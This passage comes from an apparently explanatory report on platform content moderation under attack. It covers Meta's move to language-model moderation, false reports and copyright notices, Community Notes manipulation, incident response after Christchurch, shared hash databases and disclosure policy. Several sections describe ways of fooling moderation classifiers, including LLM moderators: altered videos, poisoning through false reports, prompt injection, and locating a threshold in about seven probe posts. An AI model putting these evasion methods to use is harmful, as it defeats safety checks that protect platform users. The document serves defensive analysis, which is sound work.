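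The sample also takes 50 reviewers, and it removes only 22 of the 10,700 violating posts. It gives the platform a dozen or so extra violations, which someone can examine for a shared trick that engineers can then search for. If the platform can wait ten days, five reviewers checking 2,000 posts a day between them will gather the same evidence. The method does not work for very rare content. If one passed post in a million contained a particular kind of abuse, a daily sample of 20,000 would include one about every 50 days.

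A sensible platform would therefore continuously review a small random sample of posts, check posts about to spread widely, and lower the classifier's threshold only when the sample shows altered posts scoring just below it. Reviewers should judge sampled posts without seeing the classifier's score, because people tend to defer to automated judgments.

### Meta gives more of the work to language models

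Meta, by contrast, announced in March 2026 that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for content enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. These vendors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

Meta (2026) gave accuracy, speed and language coverage as its reasons for introducing new AI systems. In early tests, the systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They also caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta previously covered about 80 languages. Meta said it would deploy each system only after it consistently outperformed current methods, and that people would still play a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against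 disabled accounts.

Meta listed areas where "adversarial actors are constantly changing their tactics", such as drug sales and scams, among the work better suited to technology. A company can indeed adapt a model faster, since it can reword the model's instructions in an afternoon, while retraining thousands of contractors takes weeks. But the model reviews every post in much the same way, so a disguise that fools it may work on every post until someone notices. A thousand contractors are unlikely to all misread the same advertisement. A platform that also uses the model to check its random samples may never notice the error.

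heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* cites a Financial Times report that language models had already replaced half of all human review requests at Meta. The company planned to raise that share to 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The newspaper's sources said the main purpose was to help pay for Meta's AI investments, but Meta denies this.

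In November several unnamed employees told the Guardian that the result was "a mess". Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that they said the systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often remove posts that should stay up. Users also found it harder than before to get such mistakes fixed. Summaries of the Guardian's article disagree about how many reviewers had gone. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026), one employee who went to raise problems with particular teams found that the whole team no longer existed.

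Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. The employees' accounts and Meta's averages could both be accurate. Suppose people and a model review the same 10,000 posts, 200 of which attackers have altered. People might misjudge 1,000 posts, including 20 of the altered ones, while the model misjudges 870, including 160 of the altered ones. The model would then make eight times as many mistakes as people on altered posts, but 13% fewer overall. Meta would have to publish separate results for altered content to rule this out.

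In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) welcomed the possible benefits of Meta's approach, including fewer wrongful removals and less distressing work for reviewers. They also urged Meta to publish the results of its testing and red teaming, and called for regular audits based on how the models actually perform.

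In October the Oversight Board began research on language models in moderation, intended to produce guidance for the whole industry. The research will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's system, according to the Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board asked the public how platforms should choose which posts to send to a human reviewer, how appeals should work, and how to test and audit the models. The Board mentioned bias and invented outputs in its questions, but not deliberate attacks. It would be unfortunate if the final guidance also left them out.

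### False reports

With fewer reviewers, a platform depends more on users to report what its software has missed. These reports help against evasion because a person who sees a post can recognise it even when the classifier does not. This requires a reporting channel that works. The Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* describes an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that posted a bullseye over a journalist's face. Meta escalated the matter after she complained to employees she knew.

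Until now, reporting illegal content on Facebook or Instagram in the EU has taken 11 to 20 clicks. Under commitments that the European Commission made binding on 30 November 2026, Meta has four months to cut this to two, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). The change also makes false reports easier, but it probably helps genuine users more, because someone who runs many accounts can automate the clicks that discourage a person reporting by hand.

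Organised groups file false reports. In December 2021 Meta removed a network in Vietnam whose members had submitted hundreds, and sometimes thousands, of complaints against government critics. Some members had set up fake accounts in their targets' names and then reported the real accounts as fake.

Vice's Motherboard reported in August 2021 that people were charging to get Instagram accounts banned. One seller asked about $60 per ban and used false claims of impersonation or self-harm. A grower who wants a competitor removed from a gardening network could therefore pay for a similar service without having any technical skill. Few figures exist on how often such attacks succeed, partly because platforms can't reliably identify the false reports they acted on.

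Instagram tells users that the number of reports doesn't decide whether it removes something. That policy is right, but it doesn't protect an account from one convincing false report in a category that the platform treats as urgent. Any new priority gives people another reason to file false reports. In September 2026 the Oversight Board asked Meta to prioritise AI-generated content when users report it (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*). If Meta agrees, it should expect some people to report genuine videos as fakes to get them reviewed sooner.

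### Abusive legal notices

A false legal notice can do more damage than an ordinary report because a platform that ignores it takes a legal risk. Under US copyright law, a platform can avoid liability for users' infringements if, among other things, it promptly removes material after receiving a valid notice. YouTube also closes accounts that collect three copyright strikes. In 2019 it sued Christopher Brady for sending false notices against people who made Minecraft videos and demanding money to withdraw the notices. Brady settled by agreeing to pay $25,000 and apologize.

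Attackers can also pose as copyright holders or their representatives to get content removed. The game studio Bungie sued a YouTube user in 2022 for sending 96 false notices in the name of the company that protected Bungie's copyrights. The notices led YouTube to take down videos by fans and even some of Bungie's own. In 2023, Google accused two men of using at least 65 accounts to file false copyright notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, apparently to push competitors out of its search results.

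YouTube has published one of the few measurements of abusive removal requests. In the first half of 2021, it judged that more than 8% of the videos people asked it to remove through its public web form were targets of such requests. The rate was over 30 times higher than for the tools it reserves for copyright holders with a record of valid claims. Checking who can use those tools can't explain the whole difference, because their users also had more to lose by abusing them, and the figure covers only the abuse that YouTube recognised. Still, it is good evidence that controlling access to a powerful reporting tool helps.

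### Community notes

Some platforms also let users attach corrections to posts. On X, contributors propose a "community note" and other contributors rate it. A simple majority vote would be easy to swing with fake accounts, so X looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. The core of its published method predicts each rating as:

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

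The software estimates the terms on the right from past ratings. If only one political camp likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for its popularity and its estimated helpfulness stays low. X's documentation puts the usual threshold for showing a note at a helpfulness of 0.40. A group of fifty people with the same voting history will therefore have trouble publishing a misleading note about a rival. This matters because X doesn't share advertising revenue on posts that carry a note.

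Blocking a good note is easier, because a note needs support from both sides and attackers only have to spoil its ratings on one. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), Truong, Wu and colleagues used simulated raters and found that a hostile minority of 5% to 20% could suppress the helpful notes it targeted. The method also rejected many helpful notes when there was no attack, so a missing note is weak evidence of interference.

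WIRED reported in 2023 that some contributors coordinated their ratings in private groups, and in February 2025 Elon Musk said that governments and news organisations were gaming the system. Neither measured the effect on published notes. A platform could make suppression harder by looking for accounts that rate the same notes within minutes of each other. It would have to do this carefully, because people who follow the same news also tend to rate the same notes.

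### Deciding which reports to believe

A platform can give more weight to people whose past reports proved correct. One simple formula is:

weight = (upheld reports + 1) ÷ (all reports + 10)

A user with 18 of 20 reports upheld gets a weight of 0.63, while a new account gets 0.1. Fifty new accounts then count for about as much as eight experienced reporters. This is an improvement, but it is still enough to hurt a small business if the platform automatically restricts posts when the total weight of reports reaches a threshold. It is safer to use the total only to decide which reports a person reads first, because a campaign of false reports then wastes reviewers' time without taking anything down.

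Weighting reports by the reporter's record also has drawbacks. A new user's report of a real emergency goes to the back of the queue unless the platform makes exceptions for the most serious categories. Patient attackers can earn a good record by reporting obvious spam for a month. The record also depends on the platform's accuracy. If its reviewers don't understand a slur in Amharic, people who correctly report it will look unreliable, and the platform will give their later reports less weight.

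The same problem affects suspensions under Article 23 of the DSA, although the article covers only "manifestly" unfounded reports, which gives some protection to people who are merely mistaken. A person should still check a sample of the rejected reports before the platform suspends anyone.

Privacy limits how much a platform can learn about people who report content. Some respondents to a European Data Protection Board consultation welcomed the Board's view that platforms should not have to identify people who report illegal content unless strictly necessary (EDPB, 2026). A platform can still weight reports by an account's history without knowing the owner's legal name. It can't do this for people without accounts, and ignoring their reports would silence some of those with the most reason to be afraid.

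### Trusted flaggers

The DSA also lets national regulators designate expert organisations as trusted flaggers. Platforms must handle their reports first and without undue delay, but decide for themselves whether the content is illegal. By 6 November 2026 there were 90 trusted flaggers in 22 member states (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules*). These flaggers include child protection hotlines, consumer groups and private anti-piracy firms.

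Trusted flagger status helps against both evasion and false reports. Hotline staff know how people currently disguise abuse material, and an organisation that could lose its status has a reason to report carefully. But platforms may check these reports less thoroughly because they trust the sender, so an attacker who took over a trusted flagger's account could do a lot of damage quickly.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on the trusted flagger system in May 2026. *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines* (2026) describes safeguards that include public annual reports by trusted flaggers and procedures for suspending or revoking their status. These safeguards are better suited to dealing with an organisation that grows careless over a year than with an attacker who steals its password. To guard against stolen passwords, a platform needs stronger login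 checks and an alert when a flagger that normally sends 20 reports a day suddenly sends 2,000.

The draft also recommends that authorities with the power to order removals should not be trusted flaggers, because platforms might treat their reports as orders. In October the Commission nevertheless proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, should seek trusted flagger status. Frontex would also be able to ask national authorities to issue removal orders. Jahangir reports that 28 rights organisations want the proposal withdrawn because they expect platforms to treat the agency's reports as "proxy takedown orders".

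They are right to worry about this, even though Frontex couldn't issue the orders itself. A moderator who receives a report from a border agency and knows that an order may follow has little reason to contest it. The moderator could then remove lawful posts even if nobody has made a false statement. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines in the second half of 2026 but had not done so by mid-November.

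### Appeals

However carefully a platform handles reports, some innocent users will lose posts or accounts and will need to appeal to get them back. Relying on appeals may take fewer reviewers than checking posts before removal, because most people don't appeal. In the example with the lower threshold, the classifier flags 49,500 permitted posts a day. Suppose the platform removes them all automatically and a tenth of the people who posted them appeal. If a reviewer can carefully decide 100 appeals a day, those 4,950 appeals take 50 reviewers, compared with 89 to check the extra flagged posts beforehand. But more than 44,000 people a day would permanently lose a permitted post.

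Attackers can also exploit appeals. A seller can appeal every correct removal of its advertisements in the hope that a tired reviewer restores a few, and each restored advertisement may train the classifier to accept similar ones. A platform can limit the damage by allowing one appeal per removal and having a second person confirm a reversal before it becomes a training label.

The law doesn't make clear how much of this work a person has to do. Article 20(6) of the DSA requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", and Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that this seems to allow people to supervise the system at a higher level without examining every complaint. That reading fits the wording, but it would also let a platform use one model to check another when the same trick could fool both. A person should make the decision when someone has lost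 a whole account, because a mistake would do the user far more harm than a few minutes of extra work would do the reviewer.

Many users doubt that a person reviews their appeals. The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments on its first case about a disabled account. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* quotes the Board's finding that many commenters thought the decisions were automatic, "with no human oversight, even on appeals". The commenters couldn't see inside Meta's system, so their comments are evidence of how the process looks from outside. The Board upheld the ban, but said that platforms should let users give written reasons, prioritise human review in edge cases and explain what part automation played.

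Meta's new commitments in the EU will let users give written reasons in a text box and attach up to three files, which would let the rose grower prove that the account belongs to a real business. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, questions whether that will be enough. Repro Uncensored, a campaign group that monitors online censorship, told her that it had documented more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026 and that account holders described their efforts to get redress under the DSA as largely unsuccessful. The group wants Meta to explain who examines the evidence and the Commission to press for deadlines for lifting wrongful bans.

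Nobody has shown that attackers caused those bans, and faulty automation could explain many of them. The cause makes little difference to users, but the platform needs to know it. If the platform records the cause each time it reverses a decision, it can spot clusters of reversals that began with reports from the same accounts.

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. Under Article 21 of the DSA, the platform normally pays the body's fees, while users pay little or nothing. The body usually has 90 days to decide, and its decision isn't binding. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest, reported in 2025 that it had found for the user in more than three-quarters of over 1,500 decisions. Many of those were default decisions because the platform hadn't supplied the content, and people with strong cases are more likely to complain,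 so the figure is a poor measure of how often platforms are wrong.

Ninety days is also too slow for many victims of a wrongful-removal attack. A candidate who loses an account a week before an election, or a grower who loses one in April, gains little from winning an appeal three months later. Outside bodies are more useful for exposing repeated mistakes, provided the platform corrects the cause as well as the individual case.

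### Does the Take It Down Act invite false notices?

The American Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images published without consent. A notice must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the person shown didn't consent. The Act lacks three safeguards found in copyright law. The sender of a copyright notice must state under penalty of perjury that they are authorised to act for the owner, and can be liable for damages if they knowingly lie about an infringement. The person who posted the material can also send a counter-notice to have it restored.

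Digital rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warned before the Act passed that people would use it to remove lawful material. In March 2025, President Trump told Congress, perhaps jokingly, that he would use the bill for himself because nobody was treated worse online. People abuse copyright notices despite their stronger safeguards, which supports the groups' warning.

There are also strong reasons to keep the process simple. If victims, many of whom are teenagers, have to prove their identity to a legal standard or wait for the other side to reply, the picture may spread to other sites in the meantime. A counter-notice procedure that automatically restored the image would let an abuser put it back by lying.

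The risk depends largely on whether a person reviews the notice. The Act covers only intimate images, so a reviewer can reject a false notice about a news article or a photograph of a politician in a suit within seconds. If each reviewer checks 100 notices a day, 20 reviewers can handle 2,000 a day within the 48-hour limit. Large platforms can therefore comply without removing everything on request. Lawful adult material is harder to assess because the picture doesn't show whether its subject consented to publication. Small sites with nobody on duty at the weekend will probably delete material before anyone reviews the notice.

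Congress could reduce the danger of false notices without slowing removal by penalizing people who knowingly file them and creating a right to human review after removal. The image would stay down until the reviewer decides. Platforms could offer that review without waiting for Congress, and the Digital Services Act already requires most of them to hear such appeals in the EU.

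## Responding to an attack in progress and warning other platforms

A reviewer can remove a single disguised advertisement that gets past a filter. The platform has an incident when thousands of people get past the filter in an afternoon, or when a group gets innocent accounts removed faster than staff can restore them. Staff then have little time to work out who is allowed to do what, so the platform needs a procedure in advance. The video of the 2019 Christchurch attacks is an example of what such a procedure has to handle.

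### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook Live. *Update on New Zealand*, by Facebook's deputy general counsel (Sonderby, 2019), reports that the 17-minute broadcast had fewer than 200 views while live. The first user report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended, and Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police. By then it had about 4,000 views, and a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

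In the next 24 hours Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video. It blocked more than 1.2 million of them, about 80%, at upload, before anyone could see them, and removed the other 300,000 or so after they were posted. The true share blocked was probably lower, because these figures leave out copies that Facebook never found. The Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, reported in *Broken Promises* that it could still find the video on Facebook a year later.

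Facebook had fingerprinted the original video, but copies kept getting through because people changed it. Facebook's head of product management counted over 800 visually distinct versions in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019). A core group edited the video to defeat detection and uploaded it repeatedly. Many other people altered it unintentionally, for instance by filming a television with a phone, and some websites re-cut it to attract visitors. Rosen didn't say how many copies came from each source, so the 300,000 copies don't measure deliberate evasion. Facebook caught some altered versions by comparing soundtracks, which often stayed the same when the picture changed.

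The classifiers failed for a different reason. They had few examples of such footage to learn from, and it resembled video games. Rosen argued that if the software flagged thousands of game broadcasts, reviewers could miss a real attack among them.

Facebook's rules for user reports also caused a delay. It prioritized reports about broadcasts that had just ended only if the user chose suicide as the reason. Users who reported this video chose other reasons, so their reports went through different procedures. Facebook later reviewed which reasons should get priority. In May 2019 it also began suspending people from live broadcasting for breaking certain serious rules.

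Brainbox, in an independent review for a group of investors (*Report to the investor collaboration*, 2021), was not persuaded that restricting access to live video would do much to prevent a similar crisis. It expected the measures that platforms had adopted together, described below, to be more effective.

### Starting the procedure

A platform can start its emergency procedure automatically when a measurement crosses a limit, or leave the decision to staff. In the earlier daily sampling example, the limit could be a rise from 10 violating posts to 22. An automatic trigger works at any hour, and nobody has to fear blame for a false alarm. But it can't tell an attack from a surge of posts about a big news story, and attackers might set it off deliberately to make the platform restrict everyone. It is safer to use the trigger to alert staff, who then decide whether to restrict anything. Staff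 should also act on outside reports, since the police alerted Facebook.

The platform also has to decide whether to give authority to one manager or to a committee. A manager on call can act within minutes, while a committee is less likely to overreact or give in to a government's demands. A reasonable compromise is to let the manager impose measures from an agreed list for up to four hours. A second senior person, from outside the team that runs the product, would have to approve any extension.

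### Containing the attack

For a video like the Christchurch one, the main choice is whether to block every match automatically or have a person check it first. If each reviewer checked 400 videos a day, Facebook would have needed 3,000 of the 15,000 reviewers it then had to check the 1.2 million blocked uploads in a day. YouTube told the Washington Post that it had temporarily dropped human review of videos its software flagged, because checking them took too long.

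Facebook also banned clips of the attack in news reports and in posts that condemned it. This made automatic blocking simpler, because the software didn't need to distinguish between reasons for sharing the footage, but it removed legitimate journalism. That may be justified for footage of murders, but it would be much harder to justify for a disputed claim about an election. In that case, the platform could instead avoid recommending matching posts until a person has reviewed them.

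Other attacks need different measures:

- **Wrongful removal.** If rivals are filing false reports against a rose grower, the platform should suspend automatic restrictions and have people decide.
- **Poisoning.** It should stop training on recent reports and return to a version of the classifier from before the attack, although an older version will miss newer slang.
- **Prompt injection.** It can take the language model out of use for the affected posts and send them to an ordinary classifier and to reviewers, who will be slower.

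Staff should rehearse these changes, since an emergency is a bad time to discover that nobody kept the old classifier.

### Keeping evidence and telling people

Once a platform has removed a post, it can delete the file or keep a restricted copy. Deletion protects users' privacy and removes the risk of a leak. But the police may need the file, the platform may need it if the author appeals, and engineers need it to study how it was altered. The platform should also record the classifier's version, score and threshold, or it may be unable to work out later why the post got through.

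The law sets how long platforms must keep some material. Under the EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content, hosting services must keep material for six months if they removed it under an official order or under special measures that the regulation requires. American law requires companies to keep for a year what they report to the national clearing house for child abuse material. Where no such rule applies, it is usually enough to keep material for a short, fixed period and limit access to a few named staff.

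A regulator that hears about an attack within a day can warn other platforms, but the platform's first figures will often be wrong. The platform can send a short confidential notice first and correct it later. In its summary of an incident response handbook, Policy Commons similarly advises adapting the detail and frequency of messages to the audience.

A public announcement is riskier. Rosen thought news coverage of the Christchurch video may have prompted people to look for and share it. A platform can tell users that it is removing a video without describing the alterations that get past its software. People whose posts or accounts it has restricted need a more specific explanation and instructions for appealing.

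### Reversing mistakes and ending the emergency

Emergency measures will remove some permitted posts. Most people don't appeal, so most of these mistakes will stay in place unless the platform looks for them itself. If an emergency rule removed 50,000 posts, 125 reviewers could check them all in one day. A platform that can't spare that many reviewers can start with posts from news organisations and posts that only loosely matched a known fingerprint.

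To make this possible, staff have to mark every removal made under the emergency rule. When they reverse one, they should also cancel any penalty on the account, correct the training label and withdraw any fingerprint they have shared with other companies.

Emergency measures can end on a fixed date or when the attack has subsided. A fixed date protects users from measures that outlast the emergency, as the automation introduced during the pandemic did. But it may come while people are still uploading new versions. The measures should therefore expire after perhaps 48 hours unless someone with authority renews them and records why. The fingerprints can stay on the ordinary list, because copies will keep appearing for years.

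### What had changed by 2026

The Christchurch attack led platforms to create a joint procedure through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit organisation that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. The procedure now has three kinds of activation, according to GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework*. A Perpetrator Content Incident covers footage or other material that an attacker produced. A Digital Footprint Incident covers attackers who had a significant online presence but didn't produce such material. An Incident Advisory covers events where the facts are still very unclear.

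GIFCT used the first kind after two gunmen killed three people at the Islamic Center of San Diego on 18 May 2026. GIFCT (2026) reported that it activated the procedure at 11:18 the next morning, when members were already exchanging information. It alerted all members and the US government, and members began to share fingerprints of the footage. GIFCT ended the activation about 46 hours later, citing the time since the attack and members' feedback on attempts to upload new versions. By then, members had added about 110 visually distinct items to the shared database.

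That is far fewer than the 800 versions of the Christchurch video, but it doesn't prove that platforms had become seven times better at containing such footage. Facebook's figure came from one company, while GIFCT's covered all its members and included still images. The San Diego footage also began with a much smaller audience. CBS News' *Several people watched San Diego attack live on video calls, recordings show* reports that the gunmen streamed it over a private video call on the messaging service Signal. Someone on the call pointed a second phone at the screen to show the stream to a Discord user, who recorded it. The recording later spread, including on gore websites.

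GIFCT didn't publish the number of copies or the share that members blocked at upload, so nobody can directly compare the results with those from 2019. The clearest improvement is in organisation. Facebook and other companies had to improvise in 2019, but in 2026 they had an agreed procedure for starting a joint response, sharing fingerprints, ending the response and reviewing it. The formal decision still came only the day after the attack, partly because GIFCT's Operating Board, which includes member companies, must approve a Perpetrator Content Incident. Platforms need to act on their own services before then.

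Members now use the procedure more often. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* log and later notices in its *News & Updates* show 24 activations in 2026 by 21 October, compared with 14 in all of 2025. Some of the rise may come from the broader categories that GIFCT introduced in September 2025, but activations over attackers' own footage, a category whose scope has stayed fairly stable, rose from two to ten.

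A fast response on one service can also achieve little if a copy survives elsewhere. In 2022 Twitch stopped a gunman's live broadcast from Buffalo, New York, within two minutes of the first shots. A copy on another video site, Streamable, still got more than three million views.

### Three ways to warn other platforms

Platforms share warnings through several systems, each covering a particular kind of harm. GIFCT runs a database of fingerprints of terrorist material. When a member finds such material, it adds the fingerprint without sharing the file or any user data, and other members can check their uploads against it.

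The Tech Coalition, an industry group, runs Lantern, which helps companies find people who sexually exploit children across several services. A company that bans someone for this can share a signal, such as an account name or web address, and other companies can look for related activity. This helps when an abuser evades one platform's software by moving the conversation to another platform.

StopNCII, run by the British charity SWGfL, lets adults protect their own intimate images. The software makes a fingerprint of the image on the person's device and sends only the fingerprint to participating platforms, so the victim doesn't have to show the picture to a stranger or wait for someone to post it.

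The membership and usage figures below come from GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) and membership update (2026), the Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report*, and the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025).

| System | Who takes part | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GIFCT database | 44 GIFCT members in November 2026, though not all use the database | About 2.4 million fingerprints of 408,000 distinct items at the end of 2025 |
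| Lantern | 31 companies in 2025, including three financial institutions | Over 2 million signals since launch, nearly 1 million of them in 2025 |
| StopNCII | Participating platforms; Bluesky and F2F.com were among those that joined in November 2025 | 2 million images and over 785,000 cases by November 2025 |

Large totals are weak evidence that these systems work. GIFCT's database holds 90,772 fingerprints related to Christchurch, but one video can have many fingerprints, so this is not a count of altered versions. Lantern's figures are more informative because they include the actions companies took. In 2025 its signals contributed to action against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content. That is about 77,000 actions, compared with nearly a million signals shared that year. Some signals may have led to several actions and many to none, and a company may already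 have known about an account from its own checks.

Membership also has gaps. X, which co-founded GIFCT as Twitter, left in 2025 to focus on its own safety work. TikTok joined that year, but GIFCT didn't list it among the members that had connected or were connecting to the database.

None of the three systems is mainly for reporting weaknesses in classifiers. GIFCT members can exchange such information during an incident, and after Christchurch Facebook shared some context on its methods along with the fingerprints. But if a gardening network discovers that inverted colours defeat a vendor's classifier, it has no obvious place to warn the vendor's other customers. It would have to tell the vendor and rely on it to pass the warning on.

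### When everyone makes the same mistake

Sharing fingerprints lets every platform benefit from one reviewer's work, but it can also spread that reviewer's mistakes. Suppose ten platforms use ten unrelated ways of detecting a video, and an alteration has a one in five chance of defeating each. The chance that it defeats all ten is about one in ten million. If they all use the same software and the same list, that chance is one in five. Attackers can also practise on the least careful platform before they upload the video to the others.

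The remedy is for platforms to share the list of fingerprints but use different detection methods. One platform might add audio matching, another might look for text in the video, and a third might hold back posts from new accounts. Platforms also need to add each altered copy to the list quickly, because once one platform has fingerprinted it, the others can detect it too.

If someone mistakenly adds the fingerprint of a lawful news report to a shared list, several platforms may remove the report at once. The person who posted it may win an appeal on one platform and still have the post removed from the others. An attacker who took over a member's account could add such an entry deliberately.

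Nobody at StopNCII sees the pictures, so someone could submit the fingerprint of a rival's product photograph, and neither the charity nor the platforms could tell from the fingerprint that the image wasn't intimate. A platform can prevent most of the harm by having a person look at the first match for each fingerprint. Victims would lose some privacy, but only once someone has tried to post the picture.

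### The civil-liberties objections

In 2019 Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, warned in WIRED that shared databases would lead to centralised censorship. The legal scholar evelyn douek later called such arrangements "content cartels". Both worried that a few companies could decide what people may post across much of the internet, with little outside scrutiny.

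Archivists also warn that platforms will remove some evidence of war crimes if they remove every fingerprint match. Footage of a massacre may be propaganda when a terrorist group posts it and evidence when a witness does, but its fingerprint is the same in both cases.

As GIFCT points out, an entry in its database doesn't remove anything, and each member decides what to do about a match under its own rules. But members can still remove matches automatically. Sonderby wrote that Facebook did this with copies of the Christchurch video. Brainbox judged GIFCT's database and incident protocol the most effective measures against such a crisis, but it also warned that rapid automated removals could be unjustified and hard to examine, and that platforms or governments could abuse them.

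GIFCT also points to its published criteria for entries and to the feedback members can give. It promised in its *Hash-Sharing Database Review* to implement outside recommendations on accuracy and transparency during 2025. At the end of that year, only about 2% of fingerprints had any feedback. Nearly all of that feedback agreed with the entry, but members may not have chosen those entries at random, so it is weak evidence about the other 98%.

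Some secrecy is hard to avoid, since a public list would help attackers test their alterations. Independent auditors could instead inspect a random sample of entries in confidence and publish the error rate. They would need the original files, which some members delete after a set period, so GIFCT could require members to keep the files for a sample of new entries until auditors can check them.

Lantern raises a more personal risk, because a signal can include details such as someone's date of birth or contact information. A mistaken signal could lead several services to close an innocent person's accounts, and perhaps cause trouble with a bank now that financial institutions take part. The consultancy BSR, which assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, warned that companies with too few staff might share signals or act on them without review. It also expected the benefits and risks to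 grow with membership, which has since risen from ten participants to 31.

The Tech Coalition's main safeguard is that it expects companies to review a signal by hand and find a breach of their own rules before acting. It also vets applicants and, according to its *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*, keeps governments and police out of the system. Governments can still demand the same data from a participating company, so BSR recommended admitting only companies with a robust process for handling such demands. These rules are sensible, but they help only if companies follow them when thousands of signals arrive in a day.

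### Whether platforms must report an attack

No law in the EU, Britain or the United States specifically requires a social network to report that someone has fooled its moderation software. The closest laws cover crises, crimes or breaches of computer security.

Article 36 of the DSA lets the European Commission act in a crisis, defined as extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a large part of it. On the recommendation of the European Board for Digital Services, the Commission can require very large platforms to assess whether their services are contributing to the threat, take measures and report on them. The measures can last up to three months, and the Commission can extend them by up to three more. A platform therefore has to report only after the Commission decides to act, and an attack on a filter would be relevant only as part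 of the wider crisis.

Article 48 provides for crisis protocols that platforms and authorities draw up in advance, though no platform has to join one. These protocols are a better place for rules on attacks because they can specify who contacts whom and how the platforms will protect free expression.

Under Article 18, a platform that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly inform the police or courts. This would cover a live broadcast of a shooting. The platform must report what it knows about the suspected crime, but it does not have to report how copies of the video were altered to get past its filter.

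Cybersecurity law has stricter deadlines. The EU's NIS2 directive requires medium-sized and large social networks to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month of that notification. An incident is an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. It is significant if it can cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to other people.

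An intruder who broke into a platform's fingerprint list and added innocent pictures would probably have caused an incident under this definition, which the platform would have to report if the damage was serious enough. Someone who crops a forbidden video and uploads it from an ordinary account has not broken into anything, and the service is still running. Poisoning through false user reports falls between these two cases because it corrupts the training data, but through a form that the platform invited people to use.

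The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents doesn't cover ordinary moderation software, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models. In the United States, listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. A wave of disguised posts would rarely meet that test. Britain's network security regulations cover online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services, but not social networks.

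A reporting duty could apply only when a repeatable alteration lets known child abuse or terrorist material past a large platform's fingerprint matching. Requiring a report of every successful evasion would overwhelm regulators with minor cases such as misspelled insults. Under the narrower duty, the platform would tell the regulator in confidence within 72 hours, and the regulator could warn other platforms that use the same software. The main danger is that a collection of these notices would be very useful to an attacker, so the regulator would have to protect it at least as well as the platforms protect their fingerprint lists.

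## What platforms disclose and how regulators check it

A notice to a regulator can stay confidential, but platforms also disclose a lot publicly. People whose posts are removed need to know why, and researchers need error rates to judge whether the software works. Attackers can use some of this information to write posts that the software misses.

### What to tell a user

Article 17 of the DSA requires a platform that removes or restricts a post to give the user who posted it specific reasons. The platform must state whether software detected the post or made the decision, and explain how to contest it. This requirement does not apply to "deceptive high-volume commercial content", presumably because spammers would use the reasons to get later posts past moderation.

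A platform can tell a user which rule it applied and what evidence it relied on without disclosing its classifier's scores. Suppose a gardening network removes a rose grower's photograph because its classifier mistook a bottle of plant food for a banned pesticide. If the network names the rule and the bottle, the grower can appeal with a close-up of the label. Knowing that the photograph scored 0.83 against a threshold of 0.80 would not strengthen the appeal, but a pesticide seller given the same kind of information would learn that a small change might be enough to avoid removal.

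Even telling users which word broke the rule helps some attackers, since a seller then knows which word to disguise. The network should usually accept this, because the seller can find the word anyway by posting several versions, while an innocent grower is unlikely to experiment.

### How much secrecy protects

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak, and replacing one takes years, while a key can be changed in moments. A classifier has no true key. Its threshold is a poor substitute because an attacker whose own classifier gives similar scores can halve the range of possible values with each post. Seven posts would narrow a threshold between 0 and 1 to a range of less than 0.01.

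Outsiders can work out bigger secrets too, as Deryck and colleagues did with PhotoDNA, and Hosseini and colleagues fooled Perspective without any secret information. Secrecy also discourages outsiders who would have reported a weakness, so they may never find it, while a seller with money at stake keeps looking.

Secrecy can still delay attackers. If the network changes its threshold every week, the seller has to find it again each time, and if the network also limits failed posts from new accounts, each search uses up accounts. The network should keep short-lived details like the threshold private, but design the rest of its defences assuming that attackers know how they work.

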